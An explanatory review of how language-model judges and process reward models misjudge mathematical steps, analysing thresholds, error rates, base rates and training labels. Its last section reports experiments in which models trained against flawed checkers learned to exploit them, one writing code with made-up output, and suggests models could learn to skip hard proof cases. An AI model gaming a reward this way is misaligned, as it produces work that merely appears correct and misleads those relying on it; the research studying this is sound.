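Balanced accuracy doesn't show which errors changed, but the researchers also measured the true-positive rate (TPR) and true-negative rate (TNR). Models recognized a larger share of correct solutions (TPR) on easier problems, while the share of flawed solutions they detected (TNR) had no clear relationship with difficulty. The exceptions were the two Qwen3 models tested in thinking mode, which also detected more flawed solutions on easier problems.

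The researchers think that many false rejections happen because a judge solves the problem itself, gets a wrong answer and then rejects a solution with a different answer. They had another model check GPT-4o's reviews for such mistakes, and on hard problems it found an error in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of the false rejections. This supports the explanation for a substantial minority of cases, but it doesn't prove that the errors caused the rejections, and most false rejections remain unexplained.

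Some of the false rejections may not be mistakes, because Zhou, Xu and colleagues labeled solutions by their final answers. Solutions with right answers but wrong steps are more common on harder problems, so they could partly explain why false rejections rise with difficulty.

Solving ability also can't explain why small judges are so strict on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-7B solves nearly all of the easiest problems but rejects two-thirds of correct grade-school solutions when it has to name the first error. On MR-GSM8K, models that solved most school problems made the opposite error and accepted nearly every flawed solution.

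The evidence for frontier models is also mixed. Pandit and colleagues found that the best judges on Hard2Verify tended to be the best solvers, but *AdvancedMathBench* concludes that stronger general reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model a better proof checker. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first, with a balanced F1 of 65.1, when a rejection counted only if the judge also gave the right reason. It caught 55.8% of flawed proofs by this standard, slightly more than GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort.

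## Why many judges lean towards acceptance

A judge that accepts many wrong steps may be unable to tell them from correct ones, or it may tell them apart fairly well but reject a step only when the evidence of an error is strong. Published error rates combine the effects of both problems. A different threshold or prompt can make a judge less lenient, but only better scores or better reasoning can improve its ability to tell correct steps from wrong ones.

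### Where a judge draws the line

Suppose a PRM gives five correct steps the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55, and five flawed steps the scores 0.85, 0.65, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20. Its error rates depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Flawed steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 40% |

Every row uses the same PRM. The correct step scores higher in 20 of the 25 possible pairs of one correct and one flawed step, whatever the threshold.

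Papers rarely publish the scores themselves, but a judge's two error rates allow a rough estimate of how far apart they lie. Assume that the scores of correct and flawed steps follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centers, in standard deviations, is then:

separation = z(1 − false-rejection rate) − z(false-acceptance rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Statisticians call this distance d′, and it is 0 for a judge that can't tell correct steps from flawed ones. Critic models give verdicts rather than scores, so for them d′ is only a convenient summary.

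The last column below shows both error rates the judge would have with the same separation but a threshold halfway between the two centers.

| Judge | Benchmark | False acceptance | False rejection | Separation | Both rates with the line halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRMBench | 61.3% | 6.2% | 1.3 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | PRMBench | 41.8% | 17.1% | 1.2 | 28% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | PRMBench | 38.9% | 48.5% | 0.3 | 44% |
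| GPT-5 | Hard2Verify | 21.3% | 5.6% | 2.4 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hard2Verify | 21.4% | 11.9% | 2.0 | 16% |
| o3 | Hard2Verify | 37.7% | 4.9% | 2.0 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Hard2Verify | 56.3% | 2.5% | 1.8 | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Hard2Verify | 89.9% | 1.6% | 0.9 | 33% |

By this estimate, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are equally good at telling right steps from wrong ones, and o3 accepts more wrong steps only because it has a higher threshold for rejecting a step. Claude Sonnet 4 is nearly as good at telling them apart, so most of its leniency also comes from its threshold. Llama has a lenient threshold and is also worse at telling right steps from wrong ones. With its threshold set halfway, it would accept far fewer wrong steps but would also reject a third of the correct ones.

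### Two sets of figures for Skywork-PRM-7B

Song and colleagues published two conflicting results for Skywork-PRM-7B on PRMBench. A short table in the main text gives it 30.1% accuracy on correct steps and 79.7% on flawed ones, while the full results in the appendix give 88.5% and 42.7%. Its PRMScore is 36.2 in the main text, which would rank it last among the 14 PRMs, and 65.1 in the appendix, which would rank it fourth.

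The most likely explanation is a changed threshold, but this is an inference, because the paper says only that the researchers applied each model's "specified threshold". In two of the appendix tables that cover a single kind of fault, both Skywork PRMs have low scores that contradict the main results, while the other PRMs' scores match. This suggests that the researchers changed how they handled Skywork's scores and didn't update every table. A lower threshold would also fit the direction of the change, since it makes a PRM accept more correct steps and more flawed ones.

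A change in threshold explains the size of the difference less well. If the scores followed bell curves and only the threshold had moved, the separation between the scores of correct and flawed steps would be the same in both sets of figures, but it is about 0.3 in one and 1.0 in the other. If the scores did not follow bell curves, a change in threshold could still explain both results, but only if very high scores were no more trustworthy than middling ones. The share of correct steps above the stricter threshold would be 1.5 times the share of flawed steps, and between the two thresholds it would be 1.6 times. That is possible, but the researchers may also have changed how they extracted the scores.

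### A threshold fitted on school problems

On ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues chose each Skywork PRM's threshold by its balanced F1 on GSM8K. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 82.9% of correct solutions on GSM8K but only 31.9% on OlympiadBench. If every correct step within a benchmark had the same chance of being rejected, that chance would be about 4% on GSM8K and 12% on OlympiadBench. Correct steps in olympiad solutions apparently get lower scores, so a threshold that works on school problems is too strict for them.

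The researchers also tried the best threshold for each subset:

| Skywork-PRM-7B | Correct accuracy: GSM8K threshold, own threshold | Error accuracy: GSM8K threshold, own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 69.2%, 70.9% | 43.8%, 44.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.9%, 48.1% | 17.9%, 18.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 41.9%, 58.1% | 14.0%, 14.4% |

With the new threshold, the PRM accepted about 55 more of the 339 correct solutions on OlympiadBench. Its error accuracy also rose slightly. A more lenient threshold can raise both accuracies because it removes premature flags on sound steps, which prevent a PRM from identifying the real error. The PRM still missed or mislocated four-fifths of the errors, and no threshold would have fixed that.

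A threshold that is lenient for steps can also be strict for whole solutions. Pandit and colleagues report that UniversalPRM-7B accepts 51.7% of wrong steps on Hard2Verify but rejects 72.2% of fully correct solutions, because a solution is rejected if any of its steps is rejected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepts 87.1% of correct steps but only 44.4% of correct solutions. The solution figures are based on only 18 correct solutions.

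### What the training labels teach

Developers who can't afford human labels often estimate them, as the makers of Math-Shepherd did. *DeepCritic* describes a version of the method:

1. Take a solution and cut it off after a given step.
2. Have a language model complete it several times from there.
3. Count how many completions reach the known answer.
4. Label the step according to that count.

A step that contains an error may still get a good label if the model often recovers from it, and a PRM trained on such labels learns to accept flawed steps. The PRM can also learn to reject correct steps, because they may get bad labels when the problem is too hard for the model to finish. Zheng and colleagues add that the labels depend on the model that writes the completions, so they may not suit steps written by other models.

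*DeepCritic* tries to avoid doubtful cases. In a solution with a wrong answer, it marks a step as the first error only if all completions from that step and from every later step fail, while more than half of the completions from each earlier step succeed. It discards wrong solutions in which no step meets both conditions.

Zheng and colleagues compared three PRMs trained on estimated labels with one they trained on the human labels of PRM800K. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on human labels had an error accuracy of 35.7% and a correct accuracy of 87.3%. The other three had error accuracies between 8.2% and 15.0% and correct accuracies between 43.1% and 71.1%. Better thresholds might have closed part of the gap, but probably not most of it, since Skywork gained only one point in error accuracy. The PRMs also started from different language models, and the one trained on human labels was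 built on Qwen2.5-Math, which is specialized in mathematics, so its advantage can't be attributed to the labels alone.

Human labels can also make judges lenient. PRM800K has a neutral label for steps that aren't wrong but make no progress, and both Zheng and colleagues and *DeepCritic* counted these steps as correct. This is reasonable for judging correctness, but it trains a PRM to accept redundant steps, which PRMBench counts as errors. Song and colleagues suggest training on fewer neutral steps to make PRMs better at detecting redundancy.

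### Are there too few wrong steps in the training data?

Agrawal and colleagues attribute leniency partly to imbalanced data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct, although only 14.2% of solutions are correct throughout. A flawed solution often contains several correct steps before its first mistake, so most of its labels are "correct".

Process reward models (PRMs) are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which scores each step separately and penalizes confident wrong predictions most heavily. If a step offers no clue about whether it is correct, the PRM minimizes this loss by giving it a score equal to the share of training steps labeled correct, which is 0.731. With a threshold of 0.5, the step passes. To push the score below 0.5, the evidence against a step must be more than 0.731 ÷ 0.269, or about 2.7, times as likely to appear in a wrong step as in a correct one.

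In this simple account, the imbalance only shifts the boundary between accepted and rejected steps, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.731 would undo the shift. Where most steps are correct, as in PRMBench, accepting doubtful ones keeps the total number of mistakes down, so leaning towards acceptance isn't necessarily a fault. It leads to more mistakes on Hard2Verify, where 42% of steps are wrong.

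Agrawal and colleagues argue that the loss and the imbalance together do more harm than this by rewarding fluent and plausible steps over correct ones. Their experiments don't isolate that effect. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose developers had labeled their training data by other methods, so we can infer little from the balance of PRM800K about why this PRM is lenient.

One of their control experiments is some evidence against the imbalance being the main cause. When they trained the PRM further with the ordinary loss on an enlarged dataset, false acceptance fell only from 69.3% to 67.0%. If this dataset was the collection of pairs they used for their own method, half of its steps were wrong, so balancing the data did very little. But the extra training may have been too short to undo what the PRM had already learned.

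### PRISM and the loss that compares steps

To train PRISM, Agrawal and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss with one that compares a correct next step and a wrong one after the same beginning:

loss = −log σ(score of the correct step − score of the wrong step)

The function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when the correct step scores much higher than the wrong one. The researchers got about 26,000 pairs from PRM800K's labels, and raised the total to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. They then dropped the pairs in which the PRM gave the wrong step the higher score, because they found such comparisons too hard to learn from reliably. They trained on the rest from easiest to hardest.

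The loss depends only on the gap between the scores. It pushes correct steps above wrong ones but doesn't determine where either falls relative to a threshold of 0.5, so training can change the PRM's strictness as a side effect. The published rates suggest that this happened:

| Version, on PRMBench | False acceptance | False rejection | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 69.3% | 4.6% | 1.18 |
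| Ordinary loss, enlarged data | 67.0% | 6.0% | 1.11 |
| Comparison loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.6% | 1.15 |
| The same, easiest pairs first | 60.6% | 7.2% | 1.19 |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% | 1.21 |

The separation between the scores of correct and incorrect steps hardly changes. If the original PRM's scores follow the bell curves, a threshold strict enough to reject 12.7% of correct steps would have cut its false-acceptance rate to about 49%, close to PRISM's 47.1%. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from a stricter threshold.

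PRISM also appears to rank steps better. It had a better trade-off across thresholds, and it was better at guiding searches for solutions, which uses the scores directly and needs no threshold. The calculation doesn't outweigh these results, because the real scores may not follow a bell curve. But it does suggest that the 22-point fall in false acceptance greatly overstates how much better the PRM became at recognizing errors.

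### Training a critic to look harder

Prompted critics such as GPT-4.1 were not trained as PRMs, so an imbalance in PRM labels can't directly explain their leniency. *DeepCritic* offers another explanation, that critics tend to repeat a step's reasoning instead of testing it. Its remedy starts with 4,500 long critiques in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checked each step, then either checked it again from another angle or reviewed its first verdict. A smaller model was trained on these critiques, then trained further on labeled solutions with a reward for correct verdicts.

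The first round of checks was itself lenient, misjudging 565 of 4,100 flawed steps (13.8%) but only 738 of 23,706 correct ones (3.1%). The true rates were probably higher, because the researchers kept only solutions on which the second round agreed with every human label.

On OlympiadBench, this training more than tripled the small model's error accuracy and doubled its false-rejection rate. If the model had only become stricter, it would presumably have added weaker objections to those it already made, so doubling its false rejections should at most have doubled the number of errors it located. The training therefore seems to have made the model better at finding errors as well as more likely to report them.

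More thorough checking can also produce new mistakes, and the paper's showcase example contains one. The problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. If the smallest integer is x, the sum is 4x + 12, which must equal a perfect square y². The solution concludes from this that 4 divides both y − 2 and y + 2. The untrained model accepted this step, but the trained critic wrongly rejected it on the grounds that y only has to be even.

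The solution's claim is true, although the paper treats the critic's rejection of it as correct. Since x is even, 4x + 12 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 8, so y must be even but not a multiple of 4. The critic's weaker condition would allow y = 4, which gives x = 1, an odd number. A strict grader could fault the step for omitting this argument, but the critic's stated reason is wrong.

### How wording moves the line

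Pandit and colleagues compared their two Hard2Verify prompts on all 23 critics. They treated the first step that a critic labelled "no" as its choice of first error. The error accuracies for step labels below are calculated from the published balanced accuracies, using the same subtraction as for GPT-5's earlier figure.

| Judge | Correct accuracy: first-error prompt, step labels | Error accuracy: first-error prompt, step labels |
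|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6%, 85.7% | 62.7%, 67.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 52.4%, 90.5% | 39.9%, 42.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4%, 81.0% | 52.5%, 51.3% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 88.1%, 97.6% | 30.4%, 20.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9%, 97.6% | 12.0%, 6.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.7%, 81.0% | 46.2%, 51.9% |

Labeling every step made 13 of the 23 critics, including Seed-OSS-36B and GPT-4.1, accept more correct solutions but locate fewer errors. Six, including GPT-5, improved on both measures. Three, including GPT-5-mini, accepted fewer correct solutions but located more errors. Llama-3.3-70B accepted the same number of correct solutions and located a few more errors.

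When critics were prompted for step labels, correct accuracy rose for 19 of the 23, but error accuracy rose for only 10. For most of them, the main effect was fewer objections to correct work. Pandit and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes a critic inspect each step more closely. But even the critics that improved on both measures may partly have become more lenient, because making fewer premature objections can also raise error accuracy, as it did for Skywork-PRM-7B.

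The choice of score affects which prompt looks better. With step labels, balanced accuracy rose for 19 critics, but balanced F1 rose for only 12. Pandit and colleagues recommend testing both prompts on each model. This seems sensible as long as developers look at the two accuracies separately.

PRMBench, where critics rate each step's redundancy as well as its validity, has an even more extreme example. On solutions with redundant steps, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, accepted 29.4% of correct steps and 29.9% of flawed ones. On solutions with counterfactual steps, it accepted 99.1% of correct steps and 97.6% of flawed ones. It barely distinguished correct steps from flawed ones in either case, but it went from rejecting most steps to accepting nearly all of them. This shift is not visible in its overall false-rejection rate of 19.5%.

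### When the same judge leans both ways

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of automated checkers used in training and conclude that model-based judges tend to accept too much, though not always. One language model that judged answers to MATH problems accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong responses in that test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easy to catch, but this can't explain why the model rejected so many correct ones. These figures are for whole responses, not individual steps.

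The survey also describes a judge that worked without a reference answer and whose error rates depended on what it was checking. It caught 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. It rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The same judge could therefore look far too lenient on one benchmark and far too strict on another, even with the same training, threshold and prompt.

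A judge trained mostly on flawed examples may lean towards rejection, just as one trained mostly on correct examples may lean towards acceptance. This may have happened with the Llama-2-70B judge in the MR-GSM8K tests, which was trained on slightly more flawed solutions than correct ones and then rejected most of both. So slight a majority wouldn't normally have such a large effect on a judge that could tell the two apart, but one that couldn't would do best to reject nearly everything, at least when checking solutions in the same proportions as its training data.

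## What the rates mean for the solutions a judge accepts

Someone using a judge usually needs to know how often the solutions it accepts are flawed. That depends on the base rate, the share of solutions that are flawed before any checking, as well as on the judge's error rates. Bayes' rule combines them:

flawed share of accepted solutions = b × a ÷ (b × a + (1 − b) × (1 − r))

Here b is the base rate, a is the false-acceptance rate and r is the false-rejection rate.

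The base rate of flawed solutions in Hard2Verify is 79% (158 of 200). In Pandit and colleagues' results, GPT-5 accepts 36 of the 42 correct solutions and 10 of the flawed ones, so about 22% of the solutions it accepts are flawed. GPT-4.1 accepts 41 correct solutions and 126 flawed ones, so the share is about 75%, only slightly below the 79% without checking. The last column of the table below applies the same error rates to a collection in which only 10% of solutions are flawed.

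| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted | Flawed share of accepted, 79% base rate | Flawed share of accepted, 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 42 | 158 | 79% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41 | 126 | 75% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 65 | 61% | 4.5% |
| o3 | 38 | 38 | 50% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 10 | 22% | 0.8% |

When 10% of solutions are flawed, GPT-4.1 accepts a set with a smaller share of flawed solutions than GPT-5 does when 79% are flawed, even though GPT-5 is a much better judge. These shares are uncertain because the sample is small. The 95% interval for GPT-5's 22% is about 12% to 36%.

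A low base rate makes acceptances more trustworthy but rejections less so. Out of 1,000 solutions, 100 of them flawed, the two judges would do the following:

| Judge | Correct, accepted | Flawed, accepted | Correct, rejected | Flawed, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 771 | 6 | 129 | 94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 879 | 80 | 21 | 20 |

More than half of GPT-5's rejections would be mistakes. It would accept about 73 fewer flawed solutions than GPT-4.1 but reject about 107 more correct ones, so it would be the better choice only if accepting a flawed solution did at least 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. On Hard2Verify itself, GPT-5 accepts 116 fewer flawed solutions and rejects only five more correct ones, so it is the better choice unless false rejections are far more harmful than false acceptances.

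### Base rates and error rates change together

The 10% example assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same when the base rate changes, but they would probably change too, because a lower base rate usually means easier problems or a stronger model writing the solutions.

The base rate of flawed solutions in Hard2Verify varies widely with the model that wrote them. About 94% of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions are flawed, compared with 70% of those by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5 judged them all with its overall error rates, about 56% of the Claude solutions it accepted would be flawed, compared with 15% of those it accepted from the other two models. The real gap is probably smaller, because GPT-5 catches more of the wrong steps in Claude's solutions.

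A judge can also be less useful when a stronger model writes the solutions. In the survey by Gupta and Joshi, one judge caught 68% of weak models' wrong answers but only 17% of strong models'. The following examples assume that it accepted 90% of correct responses from either kind of model. If half of a weak model's responses were wrong, 26% of those the judge accepted would be wrong. If 10% of a strong model's responses were wrong, 9.3% of those it accepted would still be wrong.

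For the same reason, precision (the share of accepted solutions that are correct) is a poor way to compare judges that have checked different solutions. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) make this point in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* about two judges they used to train code-writing models. One judge had lower precision, but the model trained with it also wrote worse programs, which would lower precision even if the judges were equally good.

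### How step errors add up

If a judge falsely rejects each correct step with probability s, independently of the others, it rejects a correct solution of n steps with probability:

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

GPT-5 rejects 5.65% of correct steps on Hard2Verify, where solutions average 9.3 steps. The formula predicts that it would reject about 42% of correct solutions, but it rejects only 14%. Other judges show the same pattern:

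| Judge | Correct steps rejected | Correct solutions rejected, predicted | Correct solutions rejected, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9% | 69% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 42% | 14.3% |
| o3 | 4.9% | 37% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 21% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 15% | 2.4% |

Neither the small sample nor the length of the solutions explains the gap. If GPT-5's true rejection rate for correct solutions were 42%, fewer than one in a thousand samples of 42 correct solutions would have six or fewer rejections. Correct solutions may be shorter than average, since Claude wrote the longest solutions and got the fewest right, but they would have to average fewer than three steps to account for GPT-5's result.

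One likely explanation is that false rejections cluster in a few solutions. The 42 correct solutions contain roughly 390 steps, and 5.65% of those is about 22. If all 22 were in the six solutions that GPT-5 rejected, each would have about four. Hard2Verify's rule about steps that build on an error makes this plausible.

Correct steps may also be harder to judge in flawed solutions than in correct ones. GPT-5 rejected 61 correct steps. If it flagged only one step in each of the six correct solutions it rejected, its false-rejection rate would be about 1.5% in correct solutions and 8% in flawed ones. A judge would produce this difference by objecting a step or two before the labelled error, or by rejecting later steps that don't depend on the error. On PRMBench, GPT-4o rejects far fewer correct steps in fault-free solutions than in altered ones. Pandit and colleagues don't report how many steps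 GPT-5 flagged in each solution, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

Even a low rate of rejecting correct steps adds up over a long proof. If the formula held for long proofs, GPT-5 would reject about 81% of correct proofs with 100 steps. Clustering would probably lower that figure, but Hard2Verify has no proofs that long to test this on.

False acceptances also cluster within solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 accepts 56.3% of wrong steps, and a flawed solution has 4.9 of them on average. If its misses were independent, it would accept every wrong step in only about 6% of solutions with that many, but it accepts 41% of flawed solutions. Solutions with only one or two wrong steps are easier to miss, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

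Different judges also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much a second opinion helps. If a second judge had GPT-5's error rates and its errors were independent, it would accept, on average, fewer than one of the 10 flawed solutions that GPT-5 accepted. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

### Choosing the best of eight answers

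A judge can get some steps wrong and still pick a correct solution from several. Song and colleagues tested how well PRMs pick solutions and compared the results with the PRMs' PRMBench scores. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a PRM scored every step. The researchers multiplied each solution's step scores, picked the solution with the highest product, and counted the pick as a success if its final answer was right.

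| PRM | PRMScore | Right answer chosen, average of MATH and OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 75.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 74.3% |
| MathMinos-7B | 54.2 | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.4% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 54.2 | 73.0% |
| Llemma-PRM-7B | 52.0 | 72.8% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 72.7% |

At least one of the eight answers was right for 88.0% of problems, and a majority vote was right for 56.1%. The seven PRMs fall within 2.4 points of each other, although their PRMScores range from 47.0 to 65.5. Song and colleagues report a rank correlation (Somers' D) of −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The two measures rank 10 of the 21 possible pairs of PRMs in the same order and 10 in the opposite order, and the remaining pair is tied on PRMScore.

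Seven PRMs are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, since unrelated rankings could easily give a correlation of 0.3 in either direction. The result also depends on which of Skywork-PRM-7B's two published PRMScores is right. With the lower one, 36.2, the measures would rank only 5 pairs of PRMs in the same order and 15 in the opposite order.

Still, there are good reasons to expect a weak relationship. PRMScore depends on the threshold, while choosing the best answer depends only on how the solutions rank. For example, suppose a PRM has a threshold of 0.5 and compares two four-step solutions whose third steps are both wrong:

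- The first reaches the right answer. The PRM scores its steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, for a product of 0.58.
- The second reaches a wrong answer. The PRM scores its steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, for a product of 0.29.

The PRM chooses the first solution and gets full credit, although it has accepted the wrong step in both.

The test also gives full credit for a right answer reached through wrong steps. This favors PRMs like Math-Shepherd, whose training labels depend on reaching the right answer. That may be why Math-Shepherd has the lowest PRMScore in the table but is second-best at choosing answers. Success at choosing answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge can check a proof.

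### Which error does more harm in training?

When developers use a judge to train a model, a false acceptance rewards bad work and a false rejection withholds a reward for good work. Gupta and Joshi compare experiments on both, but most of them use final answers or computer programs rather than judgments of individual steps:

| What the checker judged | Its errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers in arithmetic | False acceptances that the model could learn to produce | 0.6% accuracy, against 85.6% without errors |
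| Final answers in mathematics | Naturally occurring false rejections | Score of 51.8, against 54.5 with the errors repaired |
| Python programs | Random false rejections (70%) | 16.0% accuracy, against 20.8% without errors |
| Python programs | Random false acceptances (70%) | 14.6% accuracy, against 20.8% without errors |
| Python programs | Naturally occurring false acceptances | Accuracy on new problems changed by 0.2 points |
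| Solutions scored by a PRM | Both kinds, not separated | GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.1% to 31.2% |

The survey concludes that false acceptances cost more when the checker is equally informative, but the evidence for this is the single pair of experiments with 70% random errors. They come from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, who measure how informative a checker is by:

J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate

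Their model wrote eight programs for each problem, and training favored those that scored above the group's average. In theory, if errors are random, the model improves whenever J is above zero, because correct work earns rewards more often than flawed work. On whole Hard2Verify solutions, J is 0.79 for GPT-5 and 0.18 for GPT-4.1. By this theory, even training with GPT-4.1 as the judge could slowly improve a model, although three-quarters of the solutions GPT-4.1 accepts are flawed.

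Both 70% checkers have a J of 0.3, and their results differ by only 1.4 points, or about eight of the 594 test problems. Rad and colleagues say this supports their theory, but their formula for late training predicts the opposite, with faster progress when the checker makes only false acceptances. The theory fits better early in training. In it, the speed of learning is proportional to J ÷ √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of attempts that the checker rewards. For these two checkers, false rejections slow learning less than false acceptances do while more than half of the attempts are wrong, and more after that. The model started at about 13% accuracy, so false rejections should have been the less harmful error at first. Which error is more harmful may therefore also depend on the base rate.

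Gupta and Joshi also cite a paper by Plesner and colleagues as advising developers to prioritize precision, but its current version no longer supports this advice. The paper's main experiment applied errors to whole groups of programs. Under that design, swapping the false-positive and false-negative rates leaves the training signal essentially unchanged, so the experiment can't show which kind of error is worse.

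Checker errors that follow a pattern can do much more damage than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and introduced specific faults into the checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. When it accepted answers that were only close to correct, nearly every attempt was rewarded by about step 50, and the models stopped improving. Another fault led a model to write code with made-up output, which caused its accuracy to collapse to 0.6%. The false-acceptance rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, and accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low.

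False acceptances don't always grow during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that missed real bugs and found no growth in any of three model families. Close to half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks.

None of these experiments varied the two error rates of a judge that labels steps. The false acceptances on Hard2Verify seem to follow patterns, such as accepting a claim that the proof only partly justifies. A model trained with such a judge could plausibly learn to leave out the difficult cases of a proof, so the results for random errors may be too optimistic for proofs.
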